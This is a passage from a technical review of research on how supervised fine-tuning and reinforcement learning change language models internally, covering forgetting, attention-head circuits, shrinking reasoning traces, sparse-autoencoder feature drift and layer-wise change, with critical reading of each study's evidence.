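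Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that the model lost more of its older abilities after SFT than after RL, but they give no benchmark scores. They checked whether training had weakened the heads that mattered most to the original model. The correlation between a head's importance and the change in its mask was −0.125 for SFT, which was not statistically significant, and 0.022 for RL, so there is little sign that SFT particularly harmed important heads. The conference abstract of *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* suggests using the findings to design circuit-aware regularisers. Such a regulariser would have to protect the heads that support the older abilities, and the experiment doesn't identify those heads.

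It is also unclear whether RL started from the original model or the SFT model. According to the paper's methods, the researchers trained the RL model from the SFT model, so they compared SFT with SFT followed by RL. If so, the RL model inherited the changes from SFT, and its higher retention suggests that RL brought some of the original heads back into use. The share of the original circuit that it kept also rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second epochs, while the SFT model's share fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. But the paper's training curve starts both models at 100%, as if RL had begun from the original model. Either way, one run on one model cannot establish how SFT and RL differ in general.

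### Output distance and internal change

The RL model kept more of the circuit than the SFT model did, even though its outputs had a higher KL divergence from the original model's. Output distance was therefore a poor guide to internal change in this experiment. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't give the KL values, so the difference may have been small. If RL did start from the SFT model, the RL model's distance from the original could also include changes made by SFT. KL divergence can also rise without loss of accuracy, for example when a model words a correct answer differently.

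Shenfeld and colleagues had found that KL divergence predicts forgetting quite well. A curve based on it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across their language models. The two results are compatible because Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the older ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues also showed that how much a model forgets under SFT depends on which correct answers it is trained on. In a small experiment, a network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. When they chose the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute RL's advantage to training on the model's own current outputs. Removing RL's explicit KL penalty made little difference in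 most of their experiments. SFT on a different set of correct answers might therefore also have disturbed the chemistry circuit less.

### New heads after training on written reasoning

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied the attention heads that training adds to a model's circuit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on long written solutions to mathematics problems and extracted a circuit every 100 steps. To do this, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection affects the output, and kept the connections with the largest effects. They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's.

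On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the original circuit had 56 heads. SFT added 34 and RL on the same dataset added 19. About half of the heads SFT added had appeared by step 100, and most of them stayed until the end. They were mainly in the middle and late layers. SFT also added many heads to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but in the early and middle layers, so their position seems to depend on the model.

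After SFT, the Qwen model newly failed more problems than it newly solved. It often replaced a short calculation with a long one. In one example, the original model correctly found that the largest real part of an expression was 540. The SFT model also reached 540, but then kept recalculating and ended with a wrong answer. It could evidently still do the algebra, but it didn't stop when it had the answer. Unlike in the chemistry experiment, accuracy fell on mathematics itself, so ordinary tests would reveal the loss.

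To test whether the new heads mattered, Park and colleagues set the outputs of a few of them to zero. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 0% on AIME and from 56% to 0.1% on MATH, a broader set of problems. However, the scores before the intervention match those of the original model, so it is unclear which model they disabled the heads in. If it was the original, the supposedly new heads were already essential before SFT, and the circuit method had missed them.

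Setting a head's output to zero is also a crude test, because later layers may rely on the head's average output even if that average contains no information about the particular problem. Park and colleagues instead replaced heads' outputs with their averages in a version of the model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning. Accuracy on another competition fell from about 60% to about 50% whether they replaced five reasoning heads or five heads from the original circuit.

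Park and colleagues also used different prompts to find the circuits in the original model and the reasoning model, matching each model's style of answer. Some heads may therefore look new only because the text was different. These problems weaken the apparent contrast with earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly reused existing mechanisms.

RL can act through attention heads that already perform a relevant function. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied models whose prompts can include an empty reasoning block, which signals that they should answer without writing out their reasoning. It patched single heads between the original and RL-trained models, and the heads with the largest effects were among those that already attended most to the empty block.

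RL may also spread a computation over more of the network. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each an SFT model and a version trained further from it. On mathematics problems that both models in a pair solved, three of the further-trained models generally had stronger signals along their internal connections, and importance was less concentrated in a few connections. Those three had learned from their own sampled answers. The changes were weaker and less consistent in the fourth, which had learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. This agrees with the finding that RL kept a larger chemistry circuit than SFT, although these pairs also compare SFT with SFT followed by further training.

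Part of the difference between SFT and RL may come from the learning rate. Park and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times higher for SFT than for their main RL run, which by itself could produce more new heads. When Chen and colleagues cut the SFT learning rate to a tenth, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs.

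## Reasoning models that keep their answers but reason less

In the experiments on written mathematics solutions, SFT made a model write more and answer less accurately. Fine-tuning can have the opposite effect on reasoning models, which write out their working before giving a final answer. Their reasoning gets shorter, while their answers stay as accurate as before or improve.

### Movement in the hidden states

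Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, propose a score for how much a model's hidden states move while it writes a response. Let $h_t^l$ be the hidden state at layer $l$ for the $t$-th token of the response. The score uses two distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,l] = \lVert h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l\rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,l] = \lVert h_t^l - h_t^{l-1}\rVert.$$

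$\Delta_{\text{time}}$ is the change at one layer from one token to the next, and $\Delta_{\text{layer}}$ is the change that a layer makes to the current token's vector. The score, called StALT (spatiotemporal amplitude of latent transition), is the average token-to-token change, weighted towards the layers that change the vector most:

$$w_{t,l} = \frac{e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,l]/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,k]/\tau}}, \qquad s_t = \sum_{l} w_{t,l}\,\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,l], \qquad \mathrm{StALT} = \frac{s_2 + s_3 + \dots + s_T}{T-1}.$$

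Here $w_{t,l}$ is the weight of layer $l$ at token $t$, $s_t$ is the weighted change at that token, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. Both sums run over the layers, and $\tau$, which Furuya and Tanimura set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the most active layers. If a model has two layers with $\Delta_{\text{layer}}$ values of 3 and 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the values are 30 and 10, the first layer gets practically all the weight. Something like this seems to happen in the Qwen3 models, because using only the most active layer at each token predicts correct answers as well as the full formula does.

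Correct responses tend to have higher StALT scores. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, StALT separated correct from incorrect responses with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.78 for three Qwen3 reasoning models, but only 0.54 and 0.56 for two models not trained for reasoning. Response length separated them about as well for the Qwen3 models, since their shorter responses were more often correct. Among Qwen3-4B responses of similar length, StALT still predicted correctness somewhat.

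Furuya and Tanimura then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B for ten epochs on solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written for 472 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose slightly during training, while StALT fell steadily and response length fell more slowly. The rise in accuracy cannot explain the fall in StALT, because correct responses usually have higher StALT scores and more of them should have raised the average.

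They suggest that the model came to rely more on memorised patterns and less on internal computation. Memorisation is plausible because they tested the model on the same 472 problems it had trained on, which also means that the accuracy they report is not held-out accuracy. A model that remembers a solution needs less computation to reach it, whether or not it could still solve a new problem. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions outside the training data, StALT and accuracy both fell, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the loss.

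StALT is also only correlated with reasoning. Each model's score comes from its own responses, so learning to imitate DeepSeek-R1's style could change it. Running both models on the same text would remove the difference in text. StALT also depends on the size of the hidden states. In a model with RMSNorm, halving the embeddings and everything the layers add to the residual stream has practically no effect on the output but roughly halves StALT. On GPQA-Diamond, letting the original Qwen3-4B reason before answering raised its accuracy but lowered its StALT. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that recalling facts involves less movement, which lowers the average. If so, StALT can fall even when a model reasons more and answers better.

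Other fine-tuning appears to add internal structure. On the 472 problems, the released Qwen3-4B had a higher StALT than its base model, even when it answered without a reasoning trace. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) studies models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and describes their hidden states as switching between a few regimes, each with its own pattern of movement. Transitions between regimes were more differentiated in models fine-tuned for reasoning than in their base models. Transplanting these dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems, which is stronger evidence that the change is useful than a correlation would be. So fine-tuning on written reasoning doesn't always weaken a model's internal computation. The effect probably depends on the starting model and the data.

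### Information gained per written step

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, measured the written reasoning instead of the hidden states. They split each response into steps and gave the question and the first $i$ steps to a separate, untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B. They then calculated $\mathrm{PPL}_i$, that model's perplexity on the correct answer. A useful step makes the correct answer easier to predict and lowers the perplexity. The information gain of a response with $t$ steps is the average reduction per step:

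$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\mathrm{PPL}_{i-1} - \mathrm{PPL}_i\right) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_0 - \mathrm{PPL}_t}{t}.$$

In mathematics, SFT raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 51.9%, while information gain fell from 0.13 to 0.09. RL raised accuracy to 61.7% and information gain to 0.15. On medical questions, information gain fell from 0.39 to 0.22 after SFT. Accuracy also rose, though the paper's figures for the increase are inconsistent.

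The intermediate terms in the formula cancel, so the score depends only on how predictable the answer is at the end and how many steps the response took. A response that lowers the perplexity from 5 to 1 has an information gain of 1 if it takes four steps and 0.5 if it takes eight, even if every step is correct. Wu and colleagues found that SFT added redundant steps, which could explain much of the fall in information gain. The extra steps make the responses less efficient, but they aren't evidence that the model's layers have lost an ability.

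### Reasoning traces that disappear

Reasoning models usually put their working in a marked-off section called a reasoning trace, but many fine-tuning datasets contain no traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions whose responses had an explanation and an answer but no trace. They tested the models on 256 examples each of held-out chemistry questions, school mathematics problems from GSM8K and programming tasks.

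They count a trace as valid if it is complete, has some content and is clearly separate from the answer. Let $V$ be the set of responses with a valid trace, $C$ the set of correct responses, and $n$ the total number of responses. Then

$$\text{valid reasoning rate} = \frac{|V|}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy with valid reasoning} = \frac{|C \cap V|}{|V|}.$$

A valid trace can still contain mistakes or have no influence on the answer. The table gives results before and after standard SFT, using each model's default format for examples without a trace. A dash means too few valid traces remained to calculate accuracy.

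| Model | Test | Accuracy | Valid reasoning rate | Accuracy with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 28.9% → 54.1% | 73.0% → 0% | 39.6% → – |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 95.3% → 79.5% | 98.4% → 60.2% | 96.8% → 98.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 23.8% → 19.9% | 83.6% → 59.2% | 28.5% → 33.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | GSM8K | 96.5% → 41.4% | 99.6% → 44.9% | 96.9% → 92.2% |
| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 32.4% → 54.5% | 57.4% → 0.2% | 51.7% → – |
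| Llama-R1-8B | GSM8K | 85.9% → 69.9% | 93.8% → 58.6% | 89.2% → 76.0% |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 34.0% → 53.5% | 73.0% → 0% | 46.5% → – |
| Nemotron-7B | GSM8K | 94.5% → 92.4% | 100% → 99.4% | 94.5% → 92.5% |

On the chemistry questions, three models almost completely stopped producing valid traces while their held-out accuracy rose by about 20 to 25 points. Part of the gain for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B probably came from finishing their responses, since 27% of their traces had been incomplete before training. The models may also still have written out some working outside the trace, which they could learn to do from the explanations in the training responses.

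On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B became less accurate overall after training, but it was still right 98.4% of the time when it produced a valid trace. Twist and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reasons less often, not less well. However, unfinished traces may explain nearly all of the lost accuracy. After training, 21.7% of responses had an empty trace and 18.2% had an unfinished one. Correct responses with valid traces made up 59.2% of the total, so another 20.3% must have been correct without one. If no response with an unfinished trace counted as correct, the model was right in about 93% of the cases where it left the trace empty, so skipping the trace would have reduced accuracy only slightly on these fairly easy problems.

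For Llama-R1-8B, the missing traces don't seem to explain the lost accuracy either. Twist and colleagues also trained it on examples with an empty trace instead of no trace. It then produced valid traces for every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy was 70.1%, almost the same as the 69.9% in the table.

Accuracy with valid reasoning can also be misleading because it covers only the responses that still have a trace. If traces disappear mainly on hard questions, this figure can stay high even when the model's reasoning gets worse. Twist and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B gave valid and correct responses to largely the same GSM8K problems at each of the last five checkpoints. That makes random variation unlikely, but those problems could be the easier ones. The researchers also had GPT-5-mini check 100 valid traces from before training and 100 from after. It judged 94 of the earlier traces and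 92 of the later ones correct, so the remaining traces were about as good as before, at least on this test.

### Leaving the missing trace out of the loss

If a training example contains an empty trace, standard SFT raises the probability of producing an empty trace. Loss masking removes this effect. It multiplies each token's term in the loss by $m_t$, which is 0 for the tokens of the empty trace and 1 for the tokens of the response:

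$$\ell_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

The empty trace is still in the model's context when it is trained on the response, but the model is not directly trained to produce an empty trace. Because this changes only which output tokens count toward the loss, it is a simpler alternative to penalising changes in hidden states.

With masking, Qwen3-8B produced valid traces for 81.4% of chemistry questions and 99.8% of GSM8K problems, and its GSM8K accuracy was 96.5%. Nemotron-7B produced valid traces for 75.4% of the chemistry questions, and Llama-R1-8B for 61.7%. But all three models scored 9 to 13 points lower on chemistry than with standard SFT. This may be because masking trains a model to answer well after an empty trace, while at test time the model usually writes a full one first.

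Masking worked less well in other cases. Llama-R1-8B had valid traces on every GSM8K problem but only 71.7% accuracy. For Olmo-3-7B, masking raised GSM8K accuracy from 41.4% to 64.8%, still far below the original 96.5%. A variant that also left the prompt out of the loss helped some models more and others less.

Twist and colleagues compared masking with a more expensive remedy, in which GPT-5-mini wrote reasoning traces for about 90% of the training examples. Three models then produced valid traces for at least 97.9% of the chemistry questions. Olmo-3-7B did so for only 23.6%, and its GSM8K accuracy fell to 21.1%. It often stopped before completing a trace, even though the traces in its training data were complete. A lower learning rate delayed the loss of traces in most models, but these models also learned less chemistry. In a single run with the larger Qwen3-14B, standard SFT removed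 the chemistry traces and masking preserved most of them.

### What a missing trace implies about hidden computation

A written reasoning trace is output text, so its loss is a change in behaviour. This loss isn't direct evidence that the intermediate layers have lost a function. The fine-tuned model might still reason as well as before if the prompt included the beginning of a trace.

Without a reasoning trace, a model can do less computation before it answers. Each time a model writes a token, it runs through all its layers again, and later tokens can build on what it has written. A model that answers immediately makes only a few of these passes. If it is still right, it may have done the work in fewer steps, recalled the answer or used a shortcut. Accuracy on familiar questions can't show which of these happened.

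The results of *MathShikkha* show how much this can matter on unfamiliar problems. On held-out Bangla mathematics problems, three of the four models did about equally well whether they had trained on answers alone or on written reasoning followed by answers. On a separate set of school-textbook problems, all four answer-only models were 20 to 28 points less accurate than their counterparts, and three were also less accurate than before fine-tuning. For example, these were the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct:

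| Training | Held-out accuracy | Textbook problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 68.8% |
| Answers only | 49.5% | 46.5% |
| Reasoning and answers | 47.4% | 66.7% |

The gap between the two trained versions grew from 16 points on one-step textbook problems to 37 points on three-step problems. We would expect this if answering immediately leaves too little computation for longer problems. On the held-out problems, the answer-only models wrote between 7 and 26 tokens on average, compared with more than 370 for the others. The experiment therefore can't distinguish damage to the hidden layers from the effect of not writing out the reasoning. To tell them apart, the researchers would need to get the answer-only models to write out their reasoning on the same problems.

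Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, ran a similar experiment on a different task, in which an assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the correct decision alone, a single token, and tested it with and without reasoning. Their main score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the model's performance on moments when it should speak and moments when it should not.

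| Model and mode | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without reasoning | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original, with reasoning | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuned, without reasoning | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Fine-tuned, with reasoning | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at deciding without reasoning, but its score with reasoning fell from 0.536 to 0.367. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training suppressed the model's reasoning. Attempts to restore the reasoning, including starting the reasoning trace for the model, lowered performance further.

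The error rates suggest that much of the fall came from a change in how readily the model speaks. With reasoning, the fine-tuned model spoke too often, whereas the original had spoken too rarely. Averaged over moments when the model should speak and moments when it should stay silent, the share of correct decisions was 59% for the original and 57% for the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning made it only slightly worse at telling the two apart. The result only partly carried over to the larger Qwen3-30B. After the same kind of training, that model did worse with reasoning (0.562) than without it (0.713), but still better than the original had with reasoning (0.494).

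Mendi and Bent also used a form of loss masking, training the model on its own reasoning traces but applying the loss only to the final decision. The model still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but its decisions didn't improve. The researchers had used only traces that led to correct decisions, so the training contained no examples of the mistakes the model needed to fix.

Linear probes show that the decision forms earlier in the fine-tuned model than in the original. Before the original model began reasoning, a probe on its hidden states predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 achieved from the text alone. After the reasoning, the AUC was 0.98. In the fine-tuned model, which answers without reasoning, the AUC was already 0.997 at the end of the prompt. A high value is expected there because the decision is the next token. But the fine-tuned model now computes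 its decision internally before writing anything, so a reader of its output has no reasoning to check.

### Reasoning steps that are hidden states

One training method, COCONUT, teaches a model to do part of its reasoning without writing text, by feeding its last hidden state back in as the next input in place of a written token. Training starts with fully written reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with latent steps, which use these hidden states. The loss applies only to the remaining text and the answer, so the latent steps have no targets of their own.

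Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, followed this process in GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, and in a Llama model with about 1 billion. The task was to decide which of two candidates can be reached by following a chain of connections. For 405 test questions, they changed one connection so that the other candidate became the correct answer. If $A$ is the original answer and $B$ the new one, their measure of counterfactual responsiveness is

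$$\mathrm{CFR} = \Pr\left(\hat y(x') = B \mid \hat y(x) = A\right),$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the model's answer to the original question and $\hat y(x')$ its answer to the edited one. A model that follows the connections should change its answer.

As GPT-2 moved from two latent steps to three, its accuracy on the original test questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. This is a clearer case than the StALT experiment because the test questions were not in the training data. Near the end of training, the model was right on 96.8% of edited questions whose answer stayed the same, but on only 20.9% of those whose answer changed. Random guessing between the two candidates would give about 50%, so the model was systematically keeping the old answer, not just getting confused by the edits. It had probably learned a shortcut that works on ordinary questions.

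Jin and colleagues also replaced all the latent steps with random noise of the same size. The noise changed GPT-2's answers less and less often as training went on, so the answers had come to depend less on the latent steps. In the Llama model, noise changed only 4.75% of answers at the first checkpoint with latent steps and none at the end of training, so those steps may never have contributed much.

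The trend was different on GSM8K, where the model's dependence on the latent steps fell during training when it chose between two possible answers but rose when it had to produce the number itself. Choosing between two options may make shortcuts easier to find, but Jin and colleagues trained the two versions separately, so other differences could explain the result.

To find out what caused the loss of responsiveness, the researchers kept GPT-2 at two latent steps for six extra epochs. Responsiveness stayed level until the third step became latent, then fell immediately, so the fall was caused by removing the written target rather than by longer training. They then trained each latent step to predict the first token of the concept that the missing written step would have reached. This improved accuracy and raised final responsiveness from 10% to 30%, compared with 72.5% for a model that wrote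 out all its steps.

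## Hidden states that barely move while their sparse features change

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured how SFT changed a small model's hidden states, both directly and with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe each hidden state as a combination of a few active features. The hidden states pointed in almost the same direction as before training, but their SAE features were substantially different.

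Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and the last had only 50. Chopra ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same unseen examples and compared them at three of the 26 layers, using SAEs that Google had trained on the original model. In each cell below, the first number is the cosine similarity between the models' hidden states, and the second is the cosine similarity between their SAE features.

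| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

As the number of MultiNLI examples increased from 400 to 2,000, the feature similarity at layer 22 fell from 0.740 to 0.557, while the hidden-state similarity fell only from 0.971 to 0.960. Smaller SAEs gave the same overall pattern. Chopra doesn't report the models' task accuracy, so we can't tell how the change in features relates to performance.

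### How a small movement switches features

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.96} \approx 0.28$ times that length apart, which is a larger gap than the cosine suggests.

The SAE can then amplify the difference. For a hidden state $h$, it computes a score $a_i$ for each feature $i$ and sets the feature to zero unless the score exceeds a threshold:

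$$a_i = (h - b)\cdot w_i + c_i, \qquad z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \tau_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's value, $w_i$ is the direction it responds to, $\tau_i$ is its threshold, and $b$ and $c_i$ are learned constants. If the threshold is 1 and the score falls from 1.02 to 0.98, the feature falls from 1.02 to 0, so a drop of 0.04 in the score produces a drop of 1.02 in the feature. The threshold can also hide a large change, since a score that rises from −5 to 0.9 leaves the feature at zero.

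Cosine similarity has the opposite problem, because a large component shared by all hidden states can keep it high. Suppose a hidden state changes from $(10, 1)$ to $(10, -1)$. The cosine between the two is 0.98, although the second number has changed sign. If one feature responds to positive values of that number and another to negative values, the first switches off and the second switches on, so the cosine between the old and new feature vectors is 0. Language models do have such shared components. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.39 between the final hidden states of different tokens in a fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B. The SAE subtracts the constant vector $b$ before computing its features, which can remove much of the shared component.

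So the two measures can disagree without either being wrong. Chopra argues that because the SAE is frozen, any change in the features must reflect a real change in the model. That is correct, but the change could still be small or unimportant. A useful control would be to add random noise to the original hidden states, matching the size of the change from fine-tuning, and measure how far the feature similarity falls. If it also fell to about 0.56, the low score would mostly reflect the SAE's sensitivity. Chopra reports neither this control nor repeated training runs.

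Chopra also tried to identify which features SFT had affected. The method finds the main directions in which the hidden states moved, pushes the original hidden states a typical distance along each one, and counts the features that switch on or off. A language model then sorted the affected features by topic. At layer 22, features related to computer code made up 40% of those affected by MultiNLI training and 25% of those affected by GSM8K training, although neither task involves code. Refusal training seemed to affect the early layers most, with 30 affected features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22.

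These counts are less informative than they appear, because Chopra listed only the ten most affected features for each direction with an unusually large effect. Each total is therefore ten times the number of such directions. The 40% is four features out of ten, and the contrast for refusal training comes from three such directions in one layer and one in the other. Measured by feature similarity, refusal training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did. The share of features that seemed unrelated to the task also depended on the SAE. For tool calling at layer 22, it was 42.5% with the smallest dictionary and 12% with the largest.

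### Existing features in new combinations

We can trust an old model's SAE features on the new model only if the SAE can still describe the new model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this in *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (2024). SAEs trained on two pretrained models worked well on the chat versions, except for the fewer than 1% of hidden states that had extreme lengths. Transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, where the weights differed unusually much between the base and chat models.

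Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, extended the test to six pairs of pretrained and chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The share of variance that the old SAEs couldn't explain rose by about 5% when the input switched from ordinary text to chat text, and by another 2–3% when the hidden states came from the chat model. So most of the increase came from the change of text rather than the fine-tuning.

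They then looked at tokens for which the two models' hidden states differed most, with a cosine below 0.9. In the typical model, these were 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For these tokens, the overlap between the features active in the two models, measured by the Jaccard index, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since their SAEs always use exactly 100 features per token, the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of them.

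Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features instead of creating new ones. Their main evidence is the explained ratio,

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2},$$

with both squared distances averaged over tokens. Here $x_{\text{base}}$ and $x_{\text{chat}}$ are the two models' hidden states for the same token, and $\mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})$ is the old SAE's reconstruction of the new one. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7. A value below 1 means that the old features describe the new hidden state better than the old hidden state does. But the part they fail to describe is still 30–70% as large as the whole difference between the models, which leaves plenty of room for new features too.

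A test on refusal gives the clearest evidence that the recombination matters. Galichin and colleagues identified the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Only 5 of these were also among the pretrained model's top 64. A direction built from the chat model's features strongly affected whether the chat model refused, while one built from the pretrained model's features had much less effect. At least in this case, the change in active features was part of how the model had learned a new behaviour, not just an artefact of the SAE.

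This result also weakens the idea that Chopra's low similarities indicate damage, since learning anything new may require different features to be active. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and found that the shift at layer 25 was mainly in a small subset of features. None of these papers tests whether the features that became less active had supported abilities the model has since lost.

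### Where the change occurs

In Chopra's table, later layers changed most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in larger models, comparing pretrained and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest OLMo2 model, CKA stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94. The average hidden state moved by less than 1 unit in most layers but by more than 12 at the end.

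Zhao and colleagues suggest that new information overwrites old features in the last layers, while the middle layers can absorb it without losing old features. To test this, they swapped blocks of layers between the pretrained and SFT versions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points. Swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.2 points, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3 points. These differences are too small to support a conclusion without repeated runs.

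Their training experiment had larger effects. They divided each model's layers into fifths and used LoRA to train only some of them, keeping the number of trained weights about the same. These are the GSM8K results for three of the models:

| Model | All layers | Best choice of layers | Accuracy with that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | Second fifth | 37.5% |
| OLMo2-13B | 27% | Middle three fifths | 30% |
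| OLMo2-32B | 29% | Second and third fifths | 32% |

Training only the layers nearest the input or output generally did worse than training all of them. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% when only the last fifth of its layers were trained and 19% when all of them were. So the layers that change most in ordinary SFT aren't necessarily the best ones to train.

The improvement for the 7-billion-parameter model is large, but the other two are only 3 points. Zhao and colleagues compared the best of several choices for each model with a single baseline, which favours their method. The 32-billion-parameter model also scored lower than the 7-billion one, so the training or testing may not have brought out what these models can do. Training the middle layers preserved the original model's predictions slightly better than training all layers, with perplexity about 1% lower on one set of prompts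 (14.54 against 14.70).

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, gives a reason to be careful with such profiles. Later layers may change more simply because training takes larger steps there. Billa measured changes at seven depths in 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, using a distance that ignores rotation:

$$\Delta_P = \min_{R}\, \lVert X - YR\rVert_F .$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the old and new hidden states, centred and scaled to the same overall size, and $R$ can be any rotation or reflection. The change increased towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs.

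Billa then repeated some of the runs, rescaling every layer's update $\Delta W$ after each training step so that $\lVert \Delta W\rVert / \lVert W\rVert$, its size relative to the layer's weights $W$, was 0.001. If step size were the only reason the change varied with depth, a line fitted to the change at each depth should have a slope of zero. The table gives this slope for models trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text.

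| Model | Ordinary training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |

The slope disappeared in Pythia-160m, shrank in CodeGen and became steeper in GPT-2 and OPT. Billa linked this to how the layers are built. In GPT-2 and OPT, the feed-forward part of a layer receives the output of the attention part, while in Pythia and CodeGen the two parts run in parallel. But the slope under equal steps was 0.265 in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, so the distinction doesn't hold in general.

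Even if hidden-state change still increases with depth when the steps are equal, later layers may not matter more for the task. Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so a late hidden state contains the changes from all the layers before it. Billa's experiments didn't include instruction tuning, the most common use of SFT. They do show that a profile of hidden-state change mixes several causes, so we can't use the profile alone to decide which layers SFT has damaged.

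### How much two training runs differ

Some of the difference between a model before and after SFT comes from chance variation in the training run. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B several times, changing only the random seed. Each run trained for 29 steps on the same 900 examples of calling software functions.

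They represented each model as a graph of which SAE features are active together. The strength of the connection between feature $i$ at layer 14 and feature $j$ at layer 22 is roughly the average of $z_i z_j$ over 500 ordinary texts. Each graph keeps the 10,000 strongest connections, and the distance between two models is 1 minus the Jaccard index of their connections.

The fine-tuned models were at a distance of 0.057 to 0.061 from the original and 0.034 to 0.038 from one another. SFT replaced about 300 of the 10,000 connections, and two SFT runs differed in about 185. Chance variation between runs was more than half as large as the effect of training, but every SFT model was further from the original than any two were from each other. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B were also further from the original (about 0.045) than from one another (0.022 to 0.026).

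The average distance from the original was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between runs. Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a tiny probability of error. If SFT changed the graph no more than rerunning the training does, the original would be like one more run, and any of the five models could be the odd one out. The chance that it would be the original is therefore up to 1 in 5, however large the gap. With $k$ runs, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(k+1)$. They later did 20 runs, which were again all further from the original than from each other, so the p-value was 1/21, or just under 0.05.

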